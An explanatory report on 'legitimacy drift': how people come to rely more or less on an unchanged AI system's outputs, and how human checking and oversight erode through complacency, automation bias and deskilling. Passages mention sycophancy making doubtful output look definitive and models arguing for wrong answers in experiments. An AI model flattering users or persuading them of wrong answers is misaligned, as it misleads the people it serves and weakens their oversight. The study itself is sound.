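# Legitimacy drift in deployed AI systems: how trust in outputs changes while the model stays the same

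## What legitimacy drift means

Legitimacy drift occurs when people come to treat an AI system's outputs as more or less authoritative over time, and no change in the system or its accuracy explains the shift. Suppose a city housing office buys a screening tool that scores applications for emergency rent support from 1 to 100. In the first month, a caseworker reads the file, forms a view, and then looks at the score as a second opinion. A year later, she looks at the score first and closes any case that scores below 30. The office now gives the score more weight, even though the tool is the same version, receives the same kinds of applications, and is right as often as before.

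People accept an output as authoritative when they let it settle a question, where they used to treat it as one piece of evidence among several. Acceptance can rise, as in the housing office (upward drift), or fall, as when staff stop consulting a tool after one embarrassing mistake, even though its known error rate meant that occasional mistakes were expected (downward drift).

AI research has no established definition of "legitimacy drift". Searches of the web, preprint archives and news found no use of the phrase for trust in AI outputs. The definition above is therefore a working one, and the evidence for what it describes comes from research on trust, reliance, automation and legitimacy, which uses other terms.

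### What has to stay the same

A change in acceptance counts as legitimacy drift only if the model, its settings, its inputs and its task stay the same. The settings include cut-offs, instructions and the way the screen presents a result. If the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work, as distinct from the provider that built it) moves the score to the top of the page in red type, staff may follow it more often, but this is not legitimacy drift because a change in the system explains it. The task is the question that the output answers. In the housing office, the question is always how urgent an applicant's need is, but the tool's role shifts from giving advice to making the decision. Such a function shift is a common form of upward drift.

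Engineers already use "drift" for two other things. Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, as when a factory closes and the housing office gets many more applications from people who just lost their jobs. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, as when rents jump and an income that used to cover a flat no longer does. Either can make an unchanged model less accurate. In symbols, *x* is an application, *y* is the correct answer, *f(x)* is the score and *a* is the event that the caseworker accepts the score without looking further. Data drift is a change in P(*x*), and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). Legitimacy drift is a change in P(*a* | *x*, *f(x)*) while *f*, P(*x*) and P(*y* | *x*) stay the same.

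Monitoring software usually records *x*, sometimes *y*, and rarely *a*. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists the measures in current use: the average time to detect and respond to an incident, the volume of escalated support tickets, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, which show how far one distribution has moved from another. It reports a "total lack" of systems that combine technical drift with anomalies in human behaviour.

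It is also hard to know whether the model stayed the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when an organisation buys a model as a service, the provider decides how to serve it, when to release a new one and when to retire the old one, and the deployer neither makes nor observes those decisions. Staff who rely on a tool more than they did last year may be responding sensibly to an unannounced update. The same paper cites work by Turel and Kalhan (2023) in which users' aversion to an algorithm fades once they learn how it performs. That change fits the definition of legitimacy drift even though there is nothing wrong with it, so the term does not imply error.

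### Legitimacy as a belief

The sociologist Max Weber held that legitimacy lies in the beliefs of those who obey. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) quotes his claim that every system of authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". Weber distinguished traditional, charismatic and rational grounds for this belief, and his readers interpret the rational one differently. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) takes it to mean government that solves real social problems. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) takes it to mean belief in the propriety of institutions bound by rules, which is the more usual reading. The difference matters a great deal for software, because an accurate tool earns legitimacy by its results on Engel's reading, while on Abiri's people will also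 want to know what authorized its use in the decision.

A laboratory experiment by Engel and colleagues bears on whether people care more about fair procedure or about results. Participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. The recipient was chosen at random unless they paid a small fee to switch to a regime that gave them some say. The more influence a regime offered, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most participants also believed, correctly, that others would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people were buying influence to steer the money, which suggests that they cared more about the result than about fair procedure. Student donations are very different from refused rent support, but if the finding carries over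 to screening tools, people who like a tool's results may not ask who put it in charge.

Following the political theorist David Beetham, Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. The people subject to the housing tool are the applicants, whom the example has so far left out. Acceptance could rise among caseworkers while it falls among applicants, so anyone claiming drift has to say whose acceptance changed.

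Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) divides legitimacy into three kinds, and organisation researchers still use this division. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval of what an organisation does, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation being understandable and taken for granted. A caseworker might accept the score because it saves her an hour a day, or because she thinks it treats applicants alike. She might also accept it without weighing it, because scoring is how the office handles applications.

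Upward drift ends in cognitive legitimacy, when people no longer think of an alternative. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, a survey of the field, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) quote Meyer and Scott's description of perfect legitimation as a theory "confronted by no alternatives". They also recall the 1960s saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. Buyers had to justify a computer only if it came from another company. They distinguish organisations that an audience has accepted passively from those it has recently examined and found proper. Shoppers, for example, take an old food company for granted, while state inspectors check it at intervals. The company's standing is less secure with the inspectors, even if it passes every time, because it could fail the next inspection.

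Leigh Tost, who co-wrote the survey, proposed the mechanism it describes. People form most judgments of legitimacy quickly, from cues around them, then keep using those judgments until some shock prompts them to reconsider. They have to, because no shopper has time to assess the propriety of every organisation behind every item of food. A caseworker with sixty files is in much the same position.

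Two cautions apply when using this theory for AI outputs. First, it is a theory of organisations, though Deephouse and colleagues think many of its refinements may also hold for practices and routines, and following a score is a routine. Second, the word "drift" implies that legitimacy comes in degrees. Siraz, Claes and colleagues (2022), in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, treat it as a continuum and propose three new states between the two ends. Deephouse and colleagues allow for a middle but think it is unstable because strong cognitive pressures push most cases to one end or the other. If they are right, a caseworker may switch from checking to not checking within a week, and the change will look gradual only in the average over the whole office.

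An AI system also differs from a company in the source of its legitimacy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls AI's legitimacy entirely derivative, meaning it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on the system. A score on city letterhead, for example, has the city's authority behind it. Acceptance of the score can therefore change when the city's reputation changes, even if no one has thought about the tool itself.

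### Entitlement, trust and reliance

Legitimacy drift is a change in descriptive legitimacy, the belief among some audience that a system or decision-maker is entitled to their deference. Normative legitimacy is whether the system or decision-maker meets the standards that would justify following it, whatever people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt give a test of the difference. If someone says that police use of facial recognition is illegitimate, a poll showing wide support would not refute her, because she is not making a claim about public opinion.

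Trust is narrower than legitimacy. It is a person's expectation that an output is good enough to act on. A driver can trust a passenger's directions without thinking the passenger has any right to be obeyed, and a litigant can obey a ruling she is sure is mistaken. Reliance is what a person does with an output, whether they accept, change, check or reject it. A caseworker with a low opinion of a score may follow it anyway because an override needs a written explanation and a manager's signature. Her colleague may think the score is excellent and still read every file because the handbook requires it. Logs of accepted scores therefore record reliance and are weak evidence of trust. Because "accept" in the working definition covers both belief and behaviour, anyone who reports drift should say which they observed.

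### Earlier uses of the phrase, and its neighbours

The term "legitimacy drift" has a scholarly use outside AI. Stephen (2018), in *Legitimacy Deficits of International Organizations*, defines it as an organisation's loss of legitimacy through failure to adapt to a changing environment. In the case of the United Nations Security Council, he finds three sources of drift, which are that the organisation breaks its promises, the standards for judging it shift, or the relevant public changes. *Legitimacy in Time*, a conference abstract by Stephen, describes such a shift in standards, from whether the Council represented power to whether it represented the membership.

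Stephen's drift resembles the AI case. An institution can stay the same while the people who judge it change, just as an office can hire new staff or come under a new law while its software stays the same. But his drift covers only losses of legitimacy, and no work on AI outputs appears to take the term from him. Two websites have coined similar phrases with largely unrelated meanings. NHIMG's *Access legitimacy drift* refers to computer access rights that outlive the business need for them, and CFIM360's *Collective Legitimacy Drift (C.L.D.)* refers to groups that mistake their own agreement for a mandate.

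Several writers on AI have described similar ideas under other names. In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026) use "value drift" to mean the slow change in an organisation's sense of what is normal or acceptable once its staff have fitted their work around what AI does easily and persuasively. Their examples come from generative AI, which produces the texts that organisations use to explain themselves. A manager drafts performance feedback with it to avoid a hard conversation, and the judgment in the feedback becomes harder to locate. A policy team gets a polished, balanced justification for a contested decision, and the trade-offs become harder to see. Value drift changes the organisation's standard for a good reason, whereas legitimacy drift changes the standing of a system's outputs. Value drift could well cause legitimacy drift, because an office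 that has lowered its standard for reasons will accept a generated rationale more readily. Bate and Lloyd's article is an opinion piece and offers illustrations rather than measurements.

The term "governance drift" comes from *From Model Drift to Governance Drift*, which a contributor identified only as Mototsugu posted in early 2026 on a forum hosted by the European Commission. The post is not a Commission position. It distinguishes six places where drift occurs, only one of which is the AI system. The others include human judgment, the boundaries of intended use, and the division of responsibility between people and AI, and these three cover most of what happened in the housing office. The post also claims that signs of drift appear in the ordinary language of explanations, meetings and policy drafts before they appear in technical metrics. This claim could be tested, but the post gives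 no evidence for it.

A third related concept is "interpretive authority". *Interpretive Authority*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, defines it as control over the meaning of one's own internal states when a conversational system mediates them. For example, a user describes her mood and the chatbot offers a fluent reading of it. After many such exchanges, that reading becomes hard to question, even if nothing in it was false. The post places the decisive threshold at the point where the practical conditions for disagreement begin to disappear. This concept is very close to Suchman's cognitive legitimacy, though it comes from psychology. It is narrower than legitimacy drift because it applies to one person's feelings, while legitimacy drift concerns any output in any task.

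"Workflow drift" appears in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a stress test of the AI risk framework published by NIST, the US standards institute. In the test, an apparent disparity between groups prompted familiar responses because it raised issues of fair-lending law, compliance and legal exposure. Workflow drift was also visible, but it was hard to act on in a way that reduced risk. According to the paper, this is because people may see a problem in how a system is used before anyone with authority can correct it.

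As far as the texts show, none of these terms derives from another. They look like separate attempts to name something that existing vocabulary describes poorly. In *Living Above The Algorithm*, McLoughlin (2026) similarly says that management research has only begun to explain the ethical consequences of AI becoming normal in organisations.

### Whether this is only calibration

A sceptic could reply that the existing term "calibration" already covers legitimacy drift. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system for a task and how often it is right in that task. Caseworkers' calibration improves when they come to rely more on a good tool, and worsens when they come to rely on it too much. On this view, "legitimacy drift" is an unnecessary name for changes in calibration, which researchers already measure by comparing acceptance with correctness.

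The sceptic is right about many cases, including those of users who lose their aversion to an algorithm as they learn how it performs. But something can still go wrong when reliance is well calibrated. Suppose the housing tool is right 96 times in 100 for applications scoring below 30, and a caseworker who reads the whole file is right just as often. Staff who follow the tool on those applications and read the files for the rest lose no accuracy, and they are relying on the tool about as well as anyone could. Suppose also that the city's rules reserve every refusal for a caseworker who has read the file. Refusals of low-scoring applications now follow from a formula written by an engineer at the vendor, although nobody entitled to reassign the decision has done so. Comparing reliance with accuracy will not reveal this, because the decisions are as accurate as a caseworker's would be.

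Stone and Mittelstadt supply the theory behind this reply. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who may hold a power from how that person exercises it and to what ends. Magistrate Smith may decide on bail and Joe may not, even if Joe would decide just as well. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency bear on how well someone uses a power, but they don't establish that the person was entitled to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt also hold that a change in the parties to a power relation, or in the power itself, creates a new relation that needs its own authorisation. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts for decisions on detention before trial. The score gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and it let judges base their decisions on an opaque assessment.

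The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees. As Stone and Mittelstadt report his view, AI raises no new demand for legitimation because people use it inside systems that are already coercive, and it does not make the coercion more pervasive. They answer that the changed relation needs authorising even if the amount of coercion stays the same. That seems right for COMPAS, where a private company became involved. It is less clearly right for an employer that already has lawful authority to hire by any method it likes, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that existing legitimate powers need no further authorisation. Their answer is therefore persuasive where a rule or mandate reserves a decision for a particular person. Otherwise, calibration probably captures most of what matters.

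Drift like the housing office's is also a harder case than COMPAS. Someone could have asked for authorisation when courts adopted COMPAS, but the housing office's practice moved from advice to decision gradually over twelve months, so there was no specific date on which to ask.

### Why familiarity misleads

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public acceptance cannot stand in for authorisation, even if everyone affected has come to regard the tool's output as final. They grant that belief often tracks the facts, and that where it does, a measure of public support is a useful rough guide. But belief can be badly wrong, as it was about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding corporate citizens until their misconduct came out.

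Stone and Mittelstadt expect automated decision systems to widen the gap, chiefly through what they call embeddedness. As an institution becomes part of daily life, people grow more reluctant to re-evaluate it. Repeated dealings make it seem normal, and people judge it negatively less often and overlook unethical conduct more easily. They also expect the gap to widen because automation gives an illusion of objectivity, large datasets impress people, and proprietary secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. They conclude that the criteria for legitimacy should come from somewhere other than prevailing attitudes, and that auditors should then hold decision-makers to those criteria.

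If exposure alone raises acceptance, a year of rising acceptance is no evidence that a tool has earned its role, because acceptance would have risen anyway. The evidence for embeddedness, however, comes from research on institutions and digital platforms in general. Stone and Mittelstadt report no measurement of it for any particular decision system, so its size in a setting like the housing office is unknown. They also don't want to discard public belief altogether. Companies need it to keep operating, which lets campaigners put pressure on them, as Nike and Apple found when activists attacked their use of sweatshop labour.

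Abiri is more hopeful about familiarity. He separates legitimacy from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. He uses social media to show that performance does not bring recognition. Platforms greatly widened access to speech but still faced a crisis over who had the right to set the rules. He wants regulation to aim openly at recognition through three principles. Integration means placing rule-making in institutions the public already treats as authoritative. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in locally credible forms. Contestation means guaranteeing a real second look at a decision, with an impartial reviewer and a remedy.

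Abiri's familiarity concerns the form in which people receive reasons, while embeddedness comes from repetition, so the two positions do not directly contradict each other, but they are in tension in practice. A refusal letter in the city's usual plain style will make the housing tool's decisions easier to accept whether or not anyone authorised them. Abiri sees a version of this problem in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions. In his view, the board can legitimate how the company moderates speech but not its power to do so. Of his three principles, only contestation works against embeddedness, because an appeal requires someone to reopen the case.

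## How individual users come to check less

A caseworker may open fewer files than she did a year ago because her experiences with the housing office's score since then have been good. The score could still be wrong one time in ten without her noticing, because she discovers an error only when she reads the file behind it. When she accepts a score without reading the file, she learns only that nothing went visibly wrong.

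A user can come to check less through a feedback loop. She accepts a tool's score and notices no error, either because the score was right or because she did not look. Her trust rises a little, so she opens fewer files to check in the next batch. She learns only about the outputs she checks, so she now has fewer chances to notice an error. Another uneventful batch raises her trust again, even though the tool has not changed.

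### Counting unchecked outputs as correct

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 of them are right. The caseworker picks half at random, reads those files carefully and finds 50 errors. If she counts the 500 unread files as correct, she has 50 errors in 1,000 and concludes that the tool is 95% accurate. This encourages her to check only 100 of the next 1,000. She finds 10 errors and, counting the same way, concludes that the tool is 99% accurate. The tool is still 90% accurate, and it seems to improve only because she checks less.

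A user who cuts back on checking can stay calibrated about the error rate by dividing the number of errors she finds by the number of files she read. Fifty errors in 500 files and 10 errors in 100 files both give an error rate of 10%.

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of outputs the user checks, and *d* the chance that she recognises an error when she checks it. If she counts unchecked outputs as correct, the tool's apparent accuracy is 1 − *ecd*, which rises towards 100% as *c* falls. Counting only the outputs she checks gives 1 − *ed*, which does not depend on *c*.

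Counting unread files as correct leads a user to check less and less only if she also reacts mildly to the errors she finds. Suppose, for illustration, that two caseworkers each check a share of files equal to five times the error rate they believe in, and that the true rate is 10%. One knows the true rate and checks half of every batch. The other also starts at half but counts unread files as correct, so he sees an error rate of 5% and checks a quarter of the next batch. There he sees 2.5%, so he checks an eighth of the third. If each batch contains 100 errors, he misses 50, then 75, then about 88. If he multiplied by more than ten instead of five, his checking would rise despite the same miscount, because the errors he found would alarm him enough to check more of the next batch.

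A caseworker who divides the errors she finds by the number of files she checks can still misjudge the tool's accuracy. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time and she reads only 20 files, she has about a one in eight chance of finding no errors. If she opens only the files that look odd, she will probably find more errors per file than the tool makes overall, and will underrate it. If she recognises only seven errors in ten, she will put its accuracy at 93% instead of 90%, even after opening every file.

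Some evidence that people count unchecked output as correct predates language models. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites studies in which spreadsheet users who wrote their own formulas were far more likely to judge a wrong value correct than a right value incorrect. Seeing the spreadsheet produce values also made them more confident in it, although nothing indicated whether the values were right. This is close to counting unread files as correct, but these users were also judging their own work, which people have other reasons to think well of.

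### How trust carries over

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early mathematical model of changing trust in 1992. Their operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which they could leave the controls to automation or work them by hand, and rated their trust as they went along. The model predicts trust on one trial from trust on the previous trial and from how the plant behaved on both:

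*T(t)* = φ*T(t−1)* + α₁*P(t)* + α₂*P(t−1)* + β₁*F(t)* + β₂*F(t−1)* + ε*(t)*

Here *T(t)* is the operator's trust on trial *t*, and φ is the share of trust that carries over from the previous trial. *P* is the plant's performance, included for both the current and previous trials because the previous trial's performance has its own influence. *F* is the size of any fault, also included for both trials. The weights α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting the model to the operators' ratings, and ε*(t)* is the unexplained variation.

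The carry-over term makes trust change slowly. If φ were 0.6 and a single fault cut trust by 10 points, that term alone would leave trust 6 points lower on the next trial and 3.6 points lower on the one after. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on the same simulated plant, reports that the effects of both temporary and continuing faults spread over several trials.

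The plant's operators could see that something had gone wrong, but a caseworker can't unless she opens the file, so for her *F* has to mean the faults she notices. An unread file then counts as zero fault even if its score was wrong. If performance also looks steady at some level *P*, trust in this model settles at (α₁ + α₂)*P* / (1 − φ). On this reading, trust rises for a while after the last noticed error and then levels off. Lee and Moray did not fit the model to people who could choose whether to look for faults, so applying it to AI outputs is an inference.

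The thesis also distinguishes trust in automation from use of it. The way operators divided work between themselves and the automation corresponded to their trust in it combined with their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model that included both and allowed for individual bias accounted for at least 60% of the variation. A caseworker who loses confidence in her own reading of files may therefore rely more on the score without trusting it more.

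### Where the attention goes

People who know that a tool makes mistakes can still fail to check for them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on this failure, which researchers call complacency. It occurred when people had several tasks at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

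Researchers had mostly studied complacency separately from automation bias, which is following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Complacency research began with operators who watch a process, and automation bias research with people who take advice, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people allocate attention. A caseworker with sixty files both watches a process and takes advice. Reading one file properly leaves less time for the other fifty-nine, and a file with a clear score seems to need that time least. This pressure exists even without managers' targets and the fear of blame, though both add to it.

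Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the tool did not flag it. The caseworker makes an error of commission if she closes a case with a score of 22 even though the file contains an eviction notice, and an error of omission if she leaves an urgent application at the bottom of the pile because the tool gave no warning. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two types of error at the first failure after a long run of correct automation. This first failure matters for the loop because the long run of correct results has given the user reason to relax.

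Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A person can therefore leave an error in place simply because fixing it is a nuisance, whatever their opinion of the system. The experiment did not follow people over months, so it cannot show whether attitudes grow more favourable with use.

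It is hard to tell when checking less is a failure. Suppose a caseworker takes ten minutes to read a file, and an error she misses takes up 50 minutes of her time later. At an error rate of 10%, reading a file saves her five minutes on average and takes ten, so she is right to skip it if only her own time counts. But this calculation leaves out the applicant, who may lose a flat because of a missed error. A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless someone has first worked out how much checking is justified, given what is at stake and for whom.

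### Rare errors and fluent wording

People also become worse at recognising errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a search task modelled on baggage screening, in which observers looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a target, observers missed 7% of the targets. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a target, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Observers who almost always answer "no" come to answer it sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they answer "yes". (Signal detection theory can separate that change in willingness from a loss of ability.)

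If those rates carried over to a reviewer who looked at every output, she would miss 16 errors from a tool that made 100 in 1,000 outputs, and three from a tool that made 10. The more accurate tool would still do less damage, though each of its errors would be about twice as likely to be missed. The rates may not carry over, because reading an application involves reasoning and memory that spotting a hammer in a picture does not.

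The prevalence effect can produce drift even when a tool's error rate never changes, by changing what the reviewer expects. A caseworker who has just finished a training course full of deliberate mistakes expects to find more of them. After some months, she knows how rarely they turn up. Her chance of recognising one, *d*, falls, and the tool's apparent accuracy, 1 − *ecd*, rises even if she opens as many files as before.

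Wording has a similar effect on *d*. A careless human report often has gaps, odd phrasing or figures that do not add up, and readers use those signs to decide what to check. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) links fluent explanations to greater perceived credibility and cites a review by Passi and Vorvoreanu of about 60 studies on overreliance. It also notes that a model gives advice in the same voice across very different subjects. A user might test a model on cookery, which she knows, and then trust its equally confident-sounding answers on tenancy law, which she has no way to check.

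Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's preferences between answers, makes its responses more convincing without making them more correct, according to research cited in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, can make a doubtful output look definitive when it matches what the user already believed.

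*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments showing that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A reader can follow each line of a worked sum, but a paragraph on why an applicant seems low-risk gives the caseworker much less to test. People also over-rely less when they have to decide before seeing the recommendation, as the caseworker did in her first month.

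A fixed model is as fluent in its fiftieth week as in its first, so fluency alone cannot explain why users check less over time. Fluency does make errors harder to notice from the start, and users who notice few errors check less, so they notice even fewer.

### What changes with longer use

The largest body of evidence on how supervision changes with experience is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% at 750 sessions.

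Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between the user's messages, and more experienced users stopped it in around 9%. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how people supervise. A newcomer approves each step in advance, so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, and it suggests that users who approve actions automatically may still be supervising the agent. Code is also unusually easy to check afterwards, since the user can run it. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

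Anthropic's curves could rise even if no individual user changed. They group sessions by how many the account had already had, and Anthropic reports no comparison of the same people early and late. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 newcomers always use automatic approval and the other 800 never do, a rate of 20%. If 100 of the 200 and 150 of the 800 stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the rate among those who remain is 100 in 250, or 40%, though nobody has changed a habit. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached that number before Anthropic published on February 18 averaged almost five sessions a day.

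The system also changed during this period. Anthropic released new models and describes the product as improving daily. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have reduced their interventions by the right amount, since the tool failed less often. Anthropic argues that capability is only part of the explanation. The longest uninterrupted turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. But daily product improvements would also produce a smooth curve, and Anthropic lists them among the possible causes, along with growing trust and more ambitious tasks. The rise in automatic approval is therefore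 consistent with legitimacy drift but doesn't establish it.

A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This sample is useful for describing how people work with the tool, but it includes fewer than two sessions per person on average, too few to follow most of them through a change of habit.

Smaller studies give more direct evidence of how people's checking changes. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned and revised work with a group of language-model agents. They often checked intermediate results early in the session but did so less in the second half, as they hurried to finish. They were most likely to accept results unchecked when they were tired or short of time, or when they thought a change carried little risk. Most still described themselves as careful, and the average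 self-rating for the habit of verifying was 5.3 out of 7. Only 9 of their 178 pieces of feedback to the agents diagnosed a fault, and most of the others were instructions about what to do next.

Participants' trust ratings rose from 3.6 out of 7 before the task to 5.5 during it. But the first rating measured general trust in language models and the second measured trust in the system they were using, so some of the rise may come from the change in question. Participants were also more tired and closer to a deadline by the end of the session, so experience with the system may not be the only reason they checked less. Checking might have recovered the next morning, but a single session can't show whether it did.

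*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice in the experiment, though they were no more likely to ask for it. Frequent use may have taught them to rely on it, or people inclined to rely on it may have become frequent users. Each participant received advice on only two trials, so the experiment could not track how reliance changes with use.

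In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported four controlled experiments in which the same people repeatedly used an unchanged model with known errors. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a fixed version of GPT-4.5 that was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often students switched to its answer.

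With this feedback, students followed the model more often when its record was better. On the fifth question, 95% adopted its answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have been expected to switch by chance, because the students had been least sure of these questions. Even a model that had been wrong four times in a row therefore still had some influence.

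A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded students about as often as one that had been right all four times. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students and assigned feedback at random. To make the students harder to persuade on the last question, they chose one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the model argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, the model talked 67% of students out of the right answer when it had always been right before, and 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

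These results support only part of the loop. As the loop requires, people who did not learn of errors did not lower their reliance. But the loop also predicts that their reliance will rise, and it did not. In the second experiment, reliance showed no systematic change over the first four conversations in any group. Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and defer more as the model proved reliable. Instead, trust started high and fell only after evidence of error. Five conversations, which averaged a little over a minute each in the first experiment, may be too few to show a slow rise. The students may also have already gone through the loop while using chatbots at home.

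Participants in these experiments could not choose to check less, because the researchers decided who saw the correct answers and told students not to look anything up. The design therefore isolates the effect of missing feedback but leaves open whether users deprive themselves of feedback by checking less. Unlike an ordinary tool, the advisor also argued for wrong answers on purpose and, in one group, was never right.

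The third experiment also bears on fluency. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from an AI assistant naming the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, the conversations persuaded 42% of students and the one-line messages 17%. Fluency alone may account for little of the gap, because the conversations also contained arguments. The one-line message was also described as a hint from an "experimental AI assistant", while the instructions for the conversations mentioned only an advisor, and the word "experimental" may have put some students off.

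In the second experiment, students with the always-wrong advisor rated it as wrong more often than those with the always-right advisor did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often. In this report's terms, their trust had begun to adjust but their reliance had not.

Ordinary life supplies some of the feedback that the second experiment withheld. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people spent two weeks rating their conversations with language models and later reconsidered the ratings. Across 182 conversations, trust changed more systematically than any other rating. People revised their views after running the code, cooking the recipe, or consulting a website or another person. Eight volunteers are too few to support an estimate for users in general, and being asked to reconsider an answer may itself prompt people to check it. But their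 reasons for revising show which tasks can interrupt the loop. Users find out within seconds when code crashes, but a housing caseworker may never hear again from a refused applicant who needed the money.

### When the ability to check declines

Checking less can also make people worse at checking. A caseworker who stops forming her own view of each file gets less practice at it and may lose confidence in her own judgment. When she does open a file, she is less likely to recognise an error, which lowers *d* further.

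The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the research took place at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and colonoscopies were then randomly assigned to be done with or without it.

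The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point drop, so the data are compatible with a small decline or a very large one. News reports of a 20% fall describe the same result in relative terms. In a regression that adjusted for the patient's sex and age, exposure to AI was associated with lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69).

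The random assignment makes it less likely that doctors saved the easy or difficult patients for unaided examinations, but it does not help with the main comparison, between earlier and later months at the same centres. No similar centre went without AI over that winter, so a change in workload, staffing or patients could have produced some of the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions against blaming AI alone for similar reasons. Budzyń and colleagues also stress the limits of an observational study.

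Even if AI did cause the fall in the detection rate, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have become used to seeing polyps marked on the screen and searched the image less actively when the marks were absent, in which case they might recover within a week of working without them. If they had lost the ability to recognise a flat adenoma, they would need retraining. Either change would lower the detection rate, so the rate alone can't show which occurred. The study provides evidence about how well doctors find polyps on their own, which they must do to check the AI, but little evidence about trust, because it didn't measure whether they had become more willing to accept the AI's judgment when it was on.

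Trials of learning can randomly assign people to use AI, which removes much of the doubt about cause. In Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some with AI tutors. Students with an ordinary chat interface scored 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. So the loss depended on what students handed over to the AI, not simply on whether they used it.

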